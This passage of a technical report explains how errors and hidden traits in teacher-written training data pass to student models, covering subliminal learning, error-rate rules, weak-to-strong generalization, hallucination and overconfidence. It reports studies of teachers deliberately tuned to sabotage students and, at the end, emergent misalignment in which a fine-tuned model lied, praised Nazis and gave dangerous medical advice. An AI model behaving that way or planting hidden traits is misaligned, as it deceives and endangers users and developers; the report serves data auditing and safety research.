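Better methods need more than the pairs. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, calculated how training on the data would change a model and found a correlation with the shift they had added to the teacher's activations. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, developed a method for finding a trait that nobody has named in advance. It requires several datasets on different tasks from the same teacher. The auditor trains a separate copy of the base model on each and records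 the change in its parameters. The skills that the students learn should vary from task to task, while a trait of the teacher should appear in every dataset to about the same degree. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets, the method estimates the direction of the trait as

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert}.$$

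Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ gives little weight to directions in which the datasets disagree. The auditor then exaggerates the change along $\hat u$ and watches what the model starts to talk about. Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences this way, but the method always returns some direction, even when the teacher has no trait to find. A harmless skill that every task uses equally could look the same as a trait.

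For an auditor without access to the models, the most useful information is which model wrote the pairs, what system prompt and earlier training it had, and which model the student started from. Hidden traits transfer best when the student starts as a copy of the teacher, as in Self-Instruct. Using a teacher from another model family reduces this risk considerably, especially for data such as numbers or code. If the two models share a starting point, the auditor should ask for tests of the teacher itself, because a trait can show in its behaviour without showing in the pairs.

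## Predicting which remaining errors the student will learn

Some wrong pairs get through every filter, and the student will learn only some of their errors. Because of how the training loss works, which errors the student learns depends less on the number of wrong pairs than on whether they are wrong in the same way.

### What the loss does with conflicting answers

Suppose that many pairs ask the same kind of question and that the answer is a single token. Let $q$ be the share of these pairs that give a certain answer, and $p$ the probability that the student currently assigns to it. Each pair with that answer pushes its score up with a strength of $1-p$, as in the example about Australia's capital. Each pair with a different answer pushes the score down with a strength of $p$. The average push is

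$$q(1-p) - (1-q)p = q - p,$$

which is zero when $p = q$. An ideal student, with unlimited data and capacity, would therefore give each answer a probability equal to its share of the pairs. Real students can come close. In the experiment on lists that stopped one entry early, the teachers made the error in about a fifth of their outputs, and so did the students after training.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 7, and the teacher gets it wrong half of the time. If the errors are spread evenly over the nine other digits, each wrong digit appears in 0.5/9, or 5.6%, of the pairs. The ideal student gives 7 a probability of 50% and each wrong digit 5.6%. If it always writes the most likely token, it will always answer correctly, even though half of its training pairs were wrong.

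A student that draws its answer at random from these probabilities will still be wrong half the time. Developers can choose a middle course by lowering a setting called temperature below 1, which favours likely tokens. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which raises the chance of a 7 from 50% to 90%.

The outcome is different if the teacher always makes the same error, such as writing 1 instead of 7. The correct answer is still the most likely one at an error rate of 49%, but at 51% the most likely answer is 1, and a student that always writes the most likely token will be wrong every time. Lowering the temperature then makes wrong answers more frequent. At an error rate of 60%, for example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of a wrong answer to 69%.

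Most real errors fall between these extremes. Let $e$ be the error rate and $w$ the share of the errors that take the most common wrong form. The correct answer stays the most likely one as long as $1 - e > ew$, or

$$e < \frac{1}{1+w}.$$

The limit is 90% when errors fall evenly on nine digits ($w = 1/9$), 67% when half of the errors are identical, and 50% when all of them are.

### Which error rate to use

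The error rate in this rule is the rate within one kind of instruction, which can be very different from the rate for the whole dataset. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 pairs ask for a conversion from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and that the teacher forgets to subtract 32 in 400 of them. Then 0.8% of the dataset is wrong, but 80% of the conversions are wrong in the same way, so the student will probably learn the wrong formula. Five thousand unrelated errors would make 10% of the dataset wrong, yet they might not change the most likely answer to any question.

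The student can learn an error specific to one kind of instruction only if it can recognise that kind from the text. If the teacher makes mistakes only when converting temperatures below zero, the student can learn the right formula for positive numbers and the wrong one for negative numbers. An auditor who calculates one error rate for all conversions might find 20% and expect no harm. If nothing in the instruction distinguishes the questions the teacher gets wrong, the student can learn only a mixture of right and wrong answers.

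A large student may also memorise individual pairs, especially if they appear many times in the training data. It can then repeat a wrong answer to one exact question while answering similar questions correctly.

### Why more data removes only random errors

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, worked out how random and systematic errors in training data affect a linear model. The model learns by least squares, choosing the parameters that make the sum of its squared prediction errors as small as possible. Some of its training data is accurate apart from random noise. The rest comes from a teacher whose answers contain random noise and may also contain a systematic error.

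In the simplest case, the model has to learn one number, and its estimate is the average of all the measurements it receives. Let there be $n$ trusted measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and $m$ measurements from the teacher with noise variance $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$ and a constant error $\delta$. The expected squared error of the estimate is then

$$\left(\frac{m\delta}{n+m}\right)^2 + \frac{n\sigma^2 + m(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}{(n+m)^2}.$$

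The second term comes from random noise. It shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows, because random errors in opposite directions cancel. The first term comes from the systematic error and grows towards $\delta^2$, because every new measurement shifts the average in the same direction.

For example, suppose we have 100 trusted measurements with a variance of 100. One teacher's measurements have the same variance but are 2 units too high on average. Another teacher's have no systematic error but four times the variance.

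| Teacher measurements added | Squared error, teacher 2 units too high | Squared error, noisier teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.93 | 0.04 |

A little data from the first teacher helps, because it reduces the noise before the systematic error has much effect. The best amount here is 14 measurements, according to the formula Ba and colleagues derived. The second teacher's data is harmful in small amounts but very useful in large ones. A developer who tries only a small sample could therefore choose the wrong teacher.

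Ba and colleagues also proved that a model cannot detect a systematic error in a part of the task that the trusted data does not cover. If the teacher wrote all the temperature conversions using the same wrong formula, that formula fits them as well as the right formula would fit correct conversions. Distinguishing the two cases requires trusted answers from the same part of the task. A language model has one other source of evidence, its earlier training, which this linear analysis does not include.

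Two experiments support the analysis. In the first, several image classifiers of varying accuracy labelled the same photographs. The useful number of photographs fell as the labels became less reliable, and a small set of trusted labels predicted that number well. In the second, Ba and colleagues trained a small mathematical language model on 128 teacher-written solutions, chosen from a pool in which about 65% were verified as correct. The model scored 85.2% when they chose solutions only for how well the problems covered the target task, and 87.3% when they also favoured solutions they predicted would improve its answers on trusted examples.

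A teacher can also be wrong because it lacks part of what the task requires. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, studied this with small neural networks. The correct output depended partly on a factor that the teacher could not represent. They measured two errors, each as half of the mean squared difference: $E_{ts}$ between teacher and student, and $E_{t_0s}$ between the correct output and the student. The quantity of interest is the gap

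$$\Delta = E_{t_0s} - E_{ts}.$$

Hara and Hino proved that making the missing factor more important leaves the training process and $E_{ts}$ unchanged but raises the student's true error and the gap, which rise faster when the true task is more complex. A developer who watches only how well the student matches the teacher could not tell a sound teacher from one that misses part of the task. Hara and Hino contrast this with earlier studies of teachers that varied around the truth, where a student with the right step size could become more accurate than its teacher.

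### An 8% error rate and an empty template

Donkii, whose error categories appeared earlier, also included two small tests of students. In the first, Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained two copies of a three-billion-parameter T5 model on 6,985 examples from 117 tasks. One copy trained on the original examples from the 17 faulty tasks, so about 8% of its training data was wrong. The other trained on corrected examples. The first copy scored 35.7 on ROUGE-L and the second scored 35.9. The first even correctly answered some of the questions that had wrong answers in its training data.

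This is weaker evidence that the errors were harmless than it seems, because the scores come from tasks that neither student had trained on. The errors were concentrated in 17 other tasks, where roughly half of the examples were wrong. A student could have learned every error in those tasks without scoring lower. Correct answers to questions that had wrong answers in the training data are better evidence, but Weber-Genzel and colleagues do not report how many there were, and they call the experiment preliminary.

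The second test covered a single kind of instruction. It used T0, a published model trained on P3, the template-based collection behind one of the Donkii datasets. One P3 template shows two questions and asks whether they have the same meaning, yes or no. A fault in the data had left the answer empty in every example that used this template. When the researchers gave T0 the template, the model always returned an empty answer.

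The rule above predicts this result. The template's wording makes this kind of instruction easy to recognise, and every example of it had the same error. Nobody trained a second T0 with the template repaired, but it is hard to think of another reason why a model would give an empty answer to a yes-or-no question every time. One faulty template would barely change the error rate for all of P3, which contains hundreds of tasks.

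### Random and patterned errors in addition

Arithmetic allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can control exactly how an answer is wrong. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 million parameters to add numbers, writing the last digit first. It first trained on correct sums of up to ten digits. In each later round, it solved problems one digit longer and then trained on its own answers, so it was both teacher and student.

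After eight rounds, the researchers replaced some of the answers to 19-digit problems with random numbers of the same length. The model still performed well when 80% of these answers were random. Its training data still included the correct answers to shorter problems, so the result does not show that a model could learn addition from scratch with 80% of its data wrong.

The student writes its answer one digit at a time, which helps explain the tolerance. When 80% of the answers are random, the first digit is still correct in 28% of the pairs, because 20% have genuine answers and another 8% match by luck. Each of the nine wrong digits appears in only 8%. When the first digit is correct, the answer is probably genuine, so the second digit is also correct about 74% of the time. A student that always writes the most likely digit can therefore start correctly even if the correct digit has only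 a narrow lead, and that lead grows with each digit.

The model did worse after training on its own errors than after training on random numbers with a similar error rate. Its own errors followed a pattern in which most wrong digits were off by one and missing digits were usually near the end of the answer.

To test whether the pattern itself caused the harm, Lee and colleagues planted several kinds of errors and continued training for five more rounds. Dropping digits near the end or changing them by one was more harmful than substituting random numbers. The planted errors did not come from the model, so its existing tendencies cannot be the only explanation. The model also tolerated more errors of both kinds when the researchers planted them in round 20 than in round 5.

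More data did not remove the patterned errors. The researchers trained ten models on sums of up to ten digits. Each model then wrote between 10,000 and one million answers to 11-digit problems and was trained further on those answers. Among models that got fewer than 98% of these problems right, those trained on more of their own answers did worse on both 11-digit and 12-digit sums. All the models trained on the same total number of 11-digit examples, because the smaller sets were repeated more often. Many different examples of a mistake therefore did more harm than a few repeated ones, perhaps because variety makes the mistake easier to learn as a general rule.

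The model memorised some individual mistakes. Its accuracy on the problems it had got wrong fell further in later rounds, but it often kept solving new and longer problems. A test that reuses training questions can therefore find copied errors that a test with new questions misses, while a test with new questions can find a wrong rule that reused questions miss.

### Wrong numbers and disordered steps in reasoning traces

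Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged the reasoning traces used to train a much larger student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems. Training on the original solutions raised the student's average score on four mathematics tests from 54.2 to 66.3.

The researchers then trained the same model on an equal number of traces that all ended in a wrong answer. It scored 63.1, which is 3.2 points lower. Most of that gap comes from AIME 2024, a test with 30 problems, where the student solved three fewer. The result leaves little doubt that wrong-answer traces can teach reasoning, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much they lower the score.

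Replacing 70% of the digits in the correct traces with random digits lowered the student's score by 4.3 points. Replacing all of them reduced the score to 2.7, far below that of the untrained model, even though the student knew arithmetic before this training. The digit example explains both results. After 70% replacement, the original digit still appears about 37% of the time, since some random digits match it, and each other digit appears about 7% of the time. After full replacement, all ten digits are equally common, so an ideal student would learn to write digits at random.

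Li and colleagues also disturbed the order of the reasoning. They divided each trace into steps and then shuffled some of them, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other traces. The clean final solution remained at the end. These are the average scores:

| Change to the steps | A third of steps | Two thirds | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
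| Replaced with steps from other traces | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

The researchers oversimplified when they concluded that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of each step matters little. Disturbing a third of the steps lowered the score by 2.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as using wrong answers or randomizing some of the digits. Changes to structure did more harm only when they disturbed most of the steps, and the most damaging change was to the content, when every digit was random. Changing 70% of the digits also can't be equated with disturbing any particular share of the steps.

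The difference between random and systematic errors fits the results better. Wrong solutions to thousands of unrelated problems have few mistakes in common, and many of their steps are probably sound. Shuffled traces tend to begin in the middle of an argument, a shared fault that a student can easily copy. After training on them, the student opened more than 92% of its responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on traces with replaced steps, the student sometimes wrote "Case 2" without a Case 1.

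The same difference explains why correct traces written towards a known answer could do more harm than traces with wrong answers. Many of the correct traces shared a pattern of stating the answer early.

### How the task and the type of noise change the result

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports much larger losses from wrong answers. It covers GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (seven billion). The researchers trained the models to classify reviews as positive or negative, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French. They damaged either the answer or the input in 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples, and scored all the models on clean test data.

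| Task and measure | Model | Clean data | 40% wrong answers | 40% with typing errors in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, accuracy | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Questions, F1 | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation, BLEU | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
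| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, and BLEU measures a similar overlap in longer phrases. Scores on the three measures can't be compared with each other, only with the clean score in the same row.

Typing and grammatical errors in the input did little harm. The loss is computed only on the answer, and a misspelt review still has the same correct label. An auditor can usually give these errors low priority, unless they change what the instruction asks for.

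Wrong answers did the most damage in the review task. A review has only two possible labels, so every error on a given review produces the same wrong label, and the limit is 50%. By the rule, a student should still learn the correct labels when 40% are wrong, but Qwen2 did barely better than chance. The rule assumes unlimited data, while a real student has to judge each new review from a limited number of similar ones, so the rule becomes less reliable as the error rate approaches the limit. For example, if the student relied on nine similar reviews, each with a 40% chance of a wrong label, the wrong label would be in the majority 27% of the time.

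For translation, the researchers replaced the correct French sentence with an unrelated one. Similar English sentences would rarely get the same wrong translation, so a few correct examples are enough to stand out. This can explain why the two larger models lost only about two points.

Question answering fits this pattern less well. The wrong answers there also came from unrelated examples, yet Qwen2 lost 18 points and Llama-2 lost 12. Training on such answers may teach the student to ignore the passage, which would be a systematic fault. This is at best part of the explanation, because an unrelated translation has just as little connection to its input.

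Some of the numbers are also erratic. Llama-2 scored 52.2 on question answering with 30% wrong answers, lower than with 40%. On the review task, it was slightly more accurate with 30% wrong labels than with clean ones. The researchers repeated the training with other random seeds only for Llama-2's review scores at 40%, so a difference of a few points elsewhere in the table is weak evidence of a real effect.

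Training on wrong solutions probably hurt Qwen2.5-32B so little mainly because of its prior knowledge. It could already solve many of the problems before training and mainly had to learn to reason at greater length. A small model learning a label from examples depends much more on those examples being right. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and none varied only the student's prior knowledge.

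Tests with artificial noise may also make students look more robust than they are. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work on BERT, an older language model. BERT tolerated randomly assigned wrong labels but lost much more accuracy when the errors depended on the content of the example, as a teacher's errors usually do.

### When the student is stronger than its teacher

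Prior knowledge matters most when a strong student learns from a weaker teacher. This happens when a developer reuses an old dataset for a new model, or chooses a small teacher to save money. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, carried out the classic experiments at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

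$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered 50% of the gap.

The student beat its teacher in almost every case. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Results for chess puzzles were mixed. In predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

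Burns and colleagues argue that the teacher's labels can draw out what a strong student already knows. If the student learned in earlier training what makes a review positive, the labels only need to show that this is the distinction to report. With unlimited training on these labels, however, the student should copy the teacher exactly, and the recovered share would fall to zero.

The students did start to move in that direction. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished its first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any pair twice, so it was learning the pattern of the teacher's errors rather than memorising repeated pairs. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy peaked would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end.

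Developers need correct answers to find that moment. When the researchers chose the stopping point with the teacher's labels instead, they gained only about 5 of the 15 points. A developer can avoid this by keeping a few hundred trusted answers out of the training data and checking the student against them during training.

Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models cannot easily fit the mistakes of small ones, at least with limited data. In initial tests with artificial errors, students recovered more of the gap when the errors were harder to imitate. Burns and colleagues also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when these contradict the teacher's labels. On the language tasks with the smallest teacher and the largest student,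 this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size.

Later work offers explanations for why a student can surpass its teacher. Shin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the important examples contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The teacher labels them correctly using the easy pattern, and the student can then learn the hard one from the same examples. Lee and colleagues believe something similar helped their model progress from short sums to sums of more than 100 digits. But the model failed when its errors built up faster than it could correct them, and it needed filters to keep improving at forward addition and multiplication. Hara and Hino showed, however, that a student that gets all its information from the teacher cannot recover a factor the teacher lacks. A pretrained student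 can do so only if it learned about that factor elsewhere.

All of these students learned by imitating answers. In reinforcement learning, a wrong recorded answer instead rewards the model for a result that sound reasoning contradicts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model whose training included reinforcement learning, discusses "answer thrashing" among other reasoning difficulties. A conflict between the reward and the model's own working is a plausible cause of it. In supervised fine-tuning, the student trains directly on the wrong text, so it may learn to write the wrong answer without any visible sign of conflict.

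### Ranking the errors found in an audit

An auditor can use the rule to decide which errors to deal with first. For each group of wrong pairs, the auditor needs to know how many pairs of that kind there are, how many are wrong, how often the wrong answers agree, and how the base model answers the same questions. The table shows three invented groups from a dataset of 50,000 pairs.

| Fault | Wrong pairs | Share of errors with the same form | Base model's usual answer | Likely effect on the student |
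|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips in long calculations | 2,000 of 10,000 | Under 1% | Often wrong | Some loss of reliability, but no particular wrong answer |
| Summaries of articles that are missing | 270 of 300 | Nearly all | Says that the article is missing | Learns to invent the article |
| One false date for a treaty | 12 of 20 | All | The correct date | Uncertain |

The calculation slips make up almost 90% of the wrong pairs but are the least likely to teach the student a specific error. The invented summaries are only 0.5% of the dataset, but their share of the answers in the situation where they occur is well above the limit of about 50%, and the student can easily recognise that situation.

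The false date is also above the limit, but twelve pairs may be too few to override what the base model has already learned. Whether the student learns the date could depend on the number of passes over the data and the size of the training steps. Correcting the twelve pairs takes less time than working out whether they matter. The ranking also leaves out wider effects, such as the misconduct that can follow training on wrong advice, so a small group of dangerous answers may deserve attention before a large group of harmless ones.

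## Effects wider than the errors themselves: invention, overconfidence and misconduct

A student can learn more from a faulty pair than the mistake in it. It may start to invent facts, express more certainty than the teacher had, or behave badly on subjects absent from the training data. Even pairs that contain only true statements can teach it to invent facts.

### True facts that the student does not know

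In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on true facts it does not know worsens its answers to other questions. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on short factual questions with correct answers.

They first measured what the model already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. If none of these 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

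The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training when accuracy on held-back questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, when the model had learned every pair, they had done a lot. If training stopped early, a model trained only on unknown facts could still answer 95.6% of questions about other facts it had reliably known before. After 50 passes, it could answer only 55.8%. For a model trained only on facts it had reliably known, the figures were 98.7% and 98.4%.

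A simple formula fitted the results well. If $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown facts that the model has learned to reproduce from a training set of size $|D|$, then its accuracy on new questions, in per cent, was about

$$36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

When half of a training set is known and half is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half scores about 40.6, and learning the unknown half lowers the score to 36.4.

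A developer can run the same check on teacher-written pairs by asking the base model each question many times before training. The check cannot separate true facts that are new to the student from false ones, because the base model will rarely produce either, but both are worth reviewing. The check would also count a misconception that teacher and student share as something the student already knows.

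Stopping early is not always enough protection, although these results suggested it was. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found harm after only three passes. They invented people with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B some of these facts in advance so that they knew exactly which facts were new to it. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four kinds of fact. When every fact of one kind was new, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on the other kinds and on questions about real people and places.

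Accuracy depended most on whether a kind of fact was entirely new. When the training data kept some familiar examples of that kind, accuracy fell slowly at first as the researchers added new facts, but when they removed the familiar examples, a small number of new facts did serious damage. The overall share of new facts in a dataset can therefore be misleading in the same way as its overall error rate. A set of 50,000 pairs might include only 200 about minor chess players, but if all of those players are new to the student, it may learn to make up answers about chess players in general.

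Dang and colleagues traced the damage to the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word affects the next one. After training on new facts, the person's name had less effect on the answer and the surrounding wording had more. The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording, even when the meaning was different. Adding a few familiar facts near the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy and attention to the name. The experiment used invented people, but the researchers found the same pattern with the real-world questions that Gekhman and colleagues had used.

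### Style travels further than knowledge

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), the best-known warning about imitation, came a year before these experiments. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, general knowledge and programming, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse.

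In one example, ChatGPT and the student were asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. Both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student's was entirely wrong. Because the two answers were equally tidy, raters without the relevant expertise could be misled.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained students on about 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT, the students were nearly as accurate as ChatGPT on similar questions. Judging by the later work on known and unknown facts, the likely reason is that such pairs mostly teach a model to recall what it already knows. Broad conversation gives a model plenty of practice at sounding like ChatGPT but little at recalling facts.

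Reasoning traces can pass on real skill, so the 2023 result needs updating for students that learn from them. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions from traces written by Kimi K3, which raised its accuracy from 1.2% to 31.0%. A stronger student, Qwen3.8-27B, surpassed the teacher after training on the same traces. But Kimi K3 had access to the correct product while writing the traces, so they were more accurate than its unaided answers, only 57.4% of which were right.

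The student copied the teacher's style of reasoning as well as its chemistry. Before training, the student, Qwen3-8B, reconsidered its reasoning in every trace, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". The teacher did so in 11% of its traces, perhaps because it was given the product or because the researchers had asked for concise answers. After training, the student did so in 13%. When the researchers told the trained student to consider alternatives, it used these phrases about 2.4 times as often, but its accuracy did not improve.

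Copying a teacher can also make a student more long-winded. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that students trained on reasoning traces wrote about 2.44 times as much as their base models, however hard the problem was. The overall spread of their response lengths resembled the teacher's, but the correlation between teacher and student lengths on individual problems was only 0.32, so the students had learned how much reasoning to write in general but not which problems need it.

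### Questions that have no right answer

An assistant should sometimes decline to answer a question as asked, but training pairs like the one in Alpaca with the invented newspaper summary can teach a student model to answer every request.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of 1,012 unusual instructions, measures how common this habit is in finished models. One of its eight categories, Question Correction, tests whether models point out flaws in questions. One question asks how many televisions a factory assembles in 20 days if its two workshops assemble 36 and 40 a day. The answer is 1,520, but the four options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A model passes by pointing out that no option is right.

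This was the weakest category for the eight leading models that the benchmark's developers compared in detail, and half of them scored below 30 out of 100. Across all the models tested, the best scores were 66 in English and 62 in Chinese. The category has only 45 questions in each language, and the models date from 2025, so the scores give at best a rough idea of what current models do.

The developers found that models did better on the benchmark as a whole when they reasoned before answering. But their figures show two Qwen3 models doing worse on flawed questions when they reasoned first.

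| Model | All categories, English | Question Correction, English | Question Correction, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 54.2 | 5.9 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 40.3 | 34.8 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 49.2 | 11.1 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 30.4 | 27.0 | 34.1 |

Reasoning models usually train on problems that have a definite answer, and this may have taught the Qwen models to always settle on an option. Reasoning itself cannot be the whole cause, since gpt-oss-120b also reasons and had the highest English score. *Inverse IFEval* attributes the habit to training data that rarely contains flawed questions. That is plausible, but the paper includes no training experiment to test it. A direct test would compare two students, one trained on the invented summaries and the other on the same instructions with answers that ask for the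 missing article.

### Confidence that the teacher did not have

A pair doesn't record how probable the teacher's answer was, so a student that memorises one sampled answer will give it with near certainty. Sampling more answers to the same question helps. If the teacher gives one date with a probability of 60% and another with 40%, five samples will all agree only about 9% of the time ($0.6^5 + 0.4^5$), so the training data will usually contain both dates and reflect some of the teacher's uncertainty.

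Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, looked for this overconfidence in language models. They trained ten students on GPT-2's answers to biomedical questions, using one answer per question. The students' answers varied less than the teacher's, consistent with the argument. When trained on five answers per question instead of one, the students gave answers closer in meaning to the correct ones, with a similarity of 0.353 instead of 0.319, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of that gain may come from having more training text.

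However, the evidence that students give narrower answers is limited. In another of their experiments, 20 students trained on the same answers from the same starting parameters gave answers that varied slightly more than the teacher's. GPT-2 is also a small model from 2019, and its student was even smaller. Mixed results are to be expected, because a student can reproduce the teacher's uncertainty when it learns from many similar questions but becomes overconfident when it memorises answers one by one.

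Distillation can also make a student fail on prompts it used to solve. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, collected such prompts and sorted the failures. On factual questions, the students often gave fluent, confident, false answers. In reasoning, they sometimes reached the right answer, started an unnecessary check and then switched to a wrong one. When the researchers gave the teachers the same text up to that point, the teachers kept the right answer in 89% to 95% of cases. Some students also began repeating a phrase and seldom recovered.

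Zhan and colleagues had deliberately tuned these students' teachers to keep their own skills but harm any model that learned from them. One student's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 52.6% to 21.5%. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the false answers come from overconfidence the teachers acquired in reinforcement learning, which can reward a guess but not an admission of ignorance.

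Their comparison students, which learned from an unmodified teacher, are closer to normal practice. When Qwen3-1.7B learned to match the probabilities of Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on the same mathematics problems fell from 52.6% to 46.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, its accuracy rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. A developer who looked only at the average of the two scores would see a clear improvement and miss the decline in mathematics.

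A student may answer confidently and still change its answer when challenged. After the 8-billion-parameter chemistry student had answered, Aneesh and colleagues told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not this was true. Its accuracy was then 3.7 percentage points lower than after a neutral request to review the answer. Two further stages of training on its own correct answers, with no teacher involved, increased this difference to 9.2 points. The base model could hardly do the task, so nobody can tell whether training on the teacher's traces made the student easier to sway.

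### Translation students that hallucinate more and translate better

The cleanest comparison comes from machine translation. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained a large teacher on millions of sentences with existing translations, then trained a smaller student on the teacher's translations of the same sentences. As a control, they trained a model of the student's size on the original translations, so the two smaller models differed only in the source of the translations they learned from. They repeated the experiment for five language pairs.

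The students translated better than the control models by the usual quality scores, but they also hallucinated more, producing text with no basis in the source. Translations that kept repeating a pair of words, such as the German "in der Regel in der Regel", were 31% more common on average, though this varied widely and one language pair showed no increase. Stock translations that a model reused for several unrelated sentences were about 14% more common.

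The students also memorised more of the original data than control models did, although they were not trained on it directly. Their training data included only about 18% of the original translations, which the teacher had reproduced word for word. Dankers and Raunak counted cases in which a model produced the full original translation from at most three quarters of the source sentence. For instance, given a Polish phrase meaning "the team of Trinidad and Tobago", a student added the word "football" from the missing part. As a share of the translations that a model reproduced exactly, such cases were 57% more common in students than in control models.

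Students also invented links of their own. One student learned to add the web address "AmarillasLatinas.net" to a phrase about the electrical industry in the Dominican Republic, because the address followed that phrase in a training pair. The teacher did not add the address when given the phrase alone. More than half of the memorised cases came from the teacher's wording rather than the original translations.

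The effect was reversed on the worst parts of the original data, where a translation might have nothing to do with its source. The teacher had often replaced such translations with sensible ones, and the student's translations scored better than both the teacher's and the control model's. Students also copied very little from translations the teacher had been unsure about. This fits the difference between random and systematic errors, since an unsure teacher tends to make mistakes with no shared pattern.

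These were specialised translation models, and the failures are rare in normal use. The experiment still shows that a student can beat a fair control on average quality while failing badly more often. Dankers and Raunak also tried briefly training the teacher on its own most reliable material before it wrote the translations. This reduced the students' repetitive hallucinations by 59%, so at least part of the problem came from the teacher's text.

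### Bad behaviour far from the training subject

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

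Their controls showed that training on code did not by itself cause this change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that models did not show it when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. The flawed code was much the same whether or not users had requested it. A model that learns to harm an unsuspecting user apparently learns something more general than one that learns to supply a requested example.

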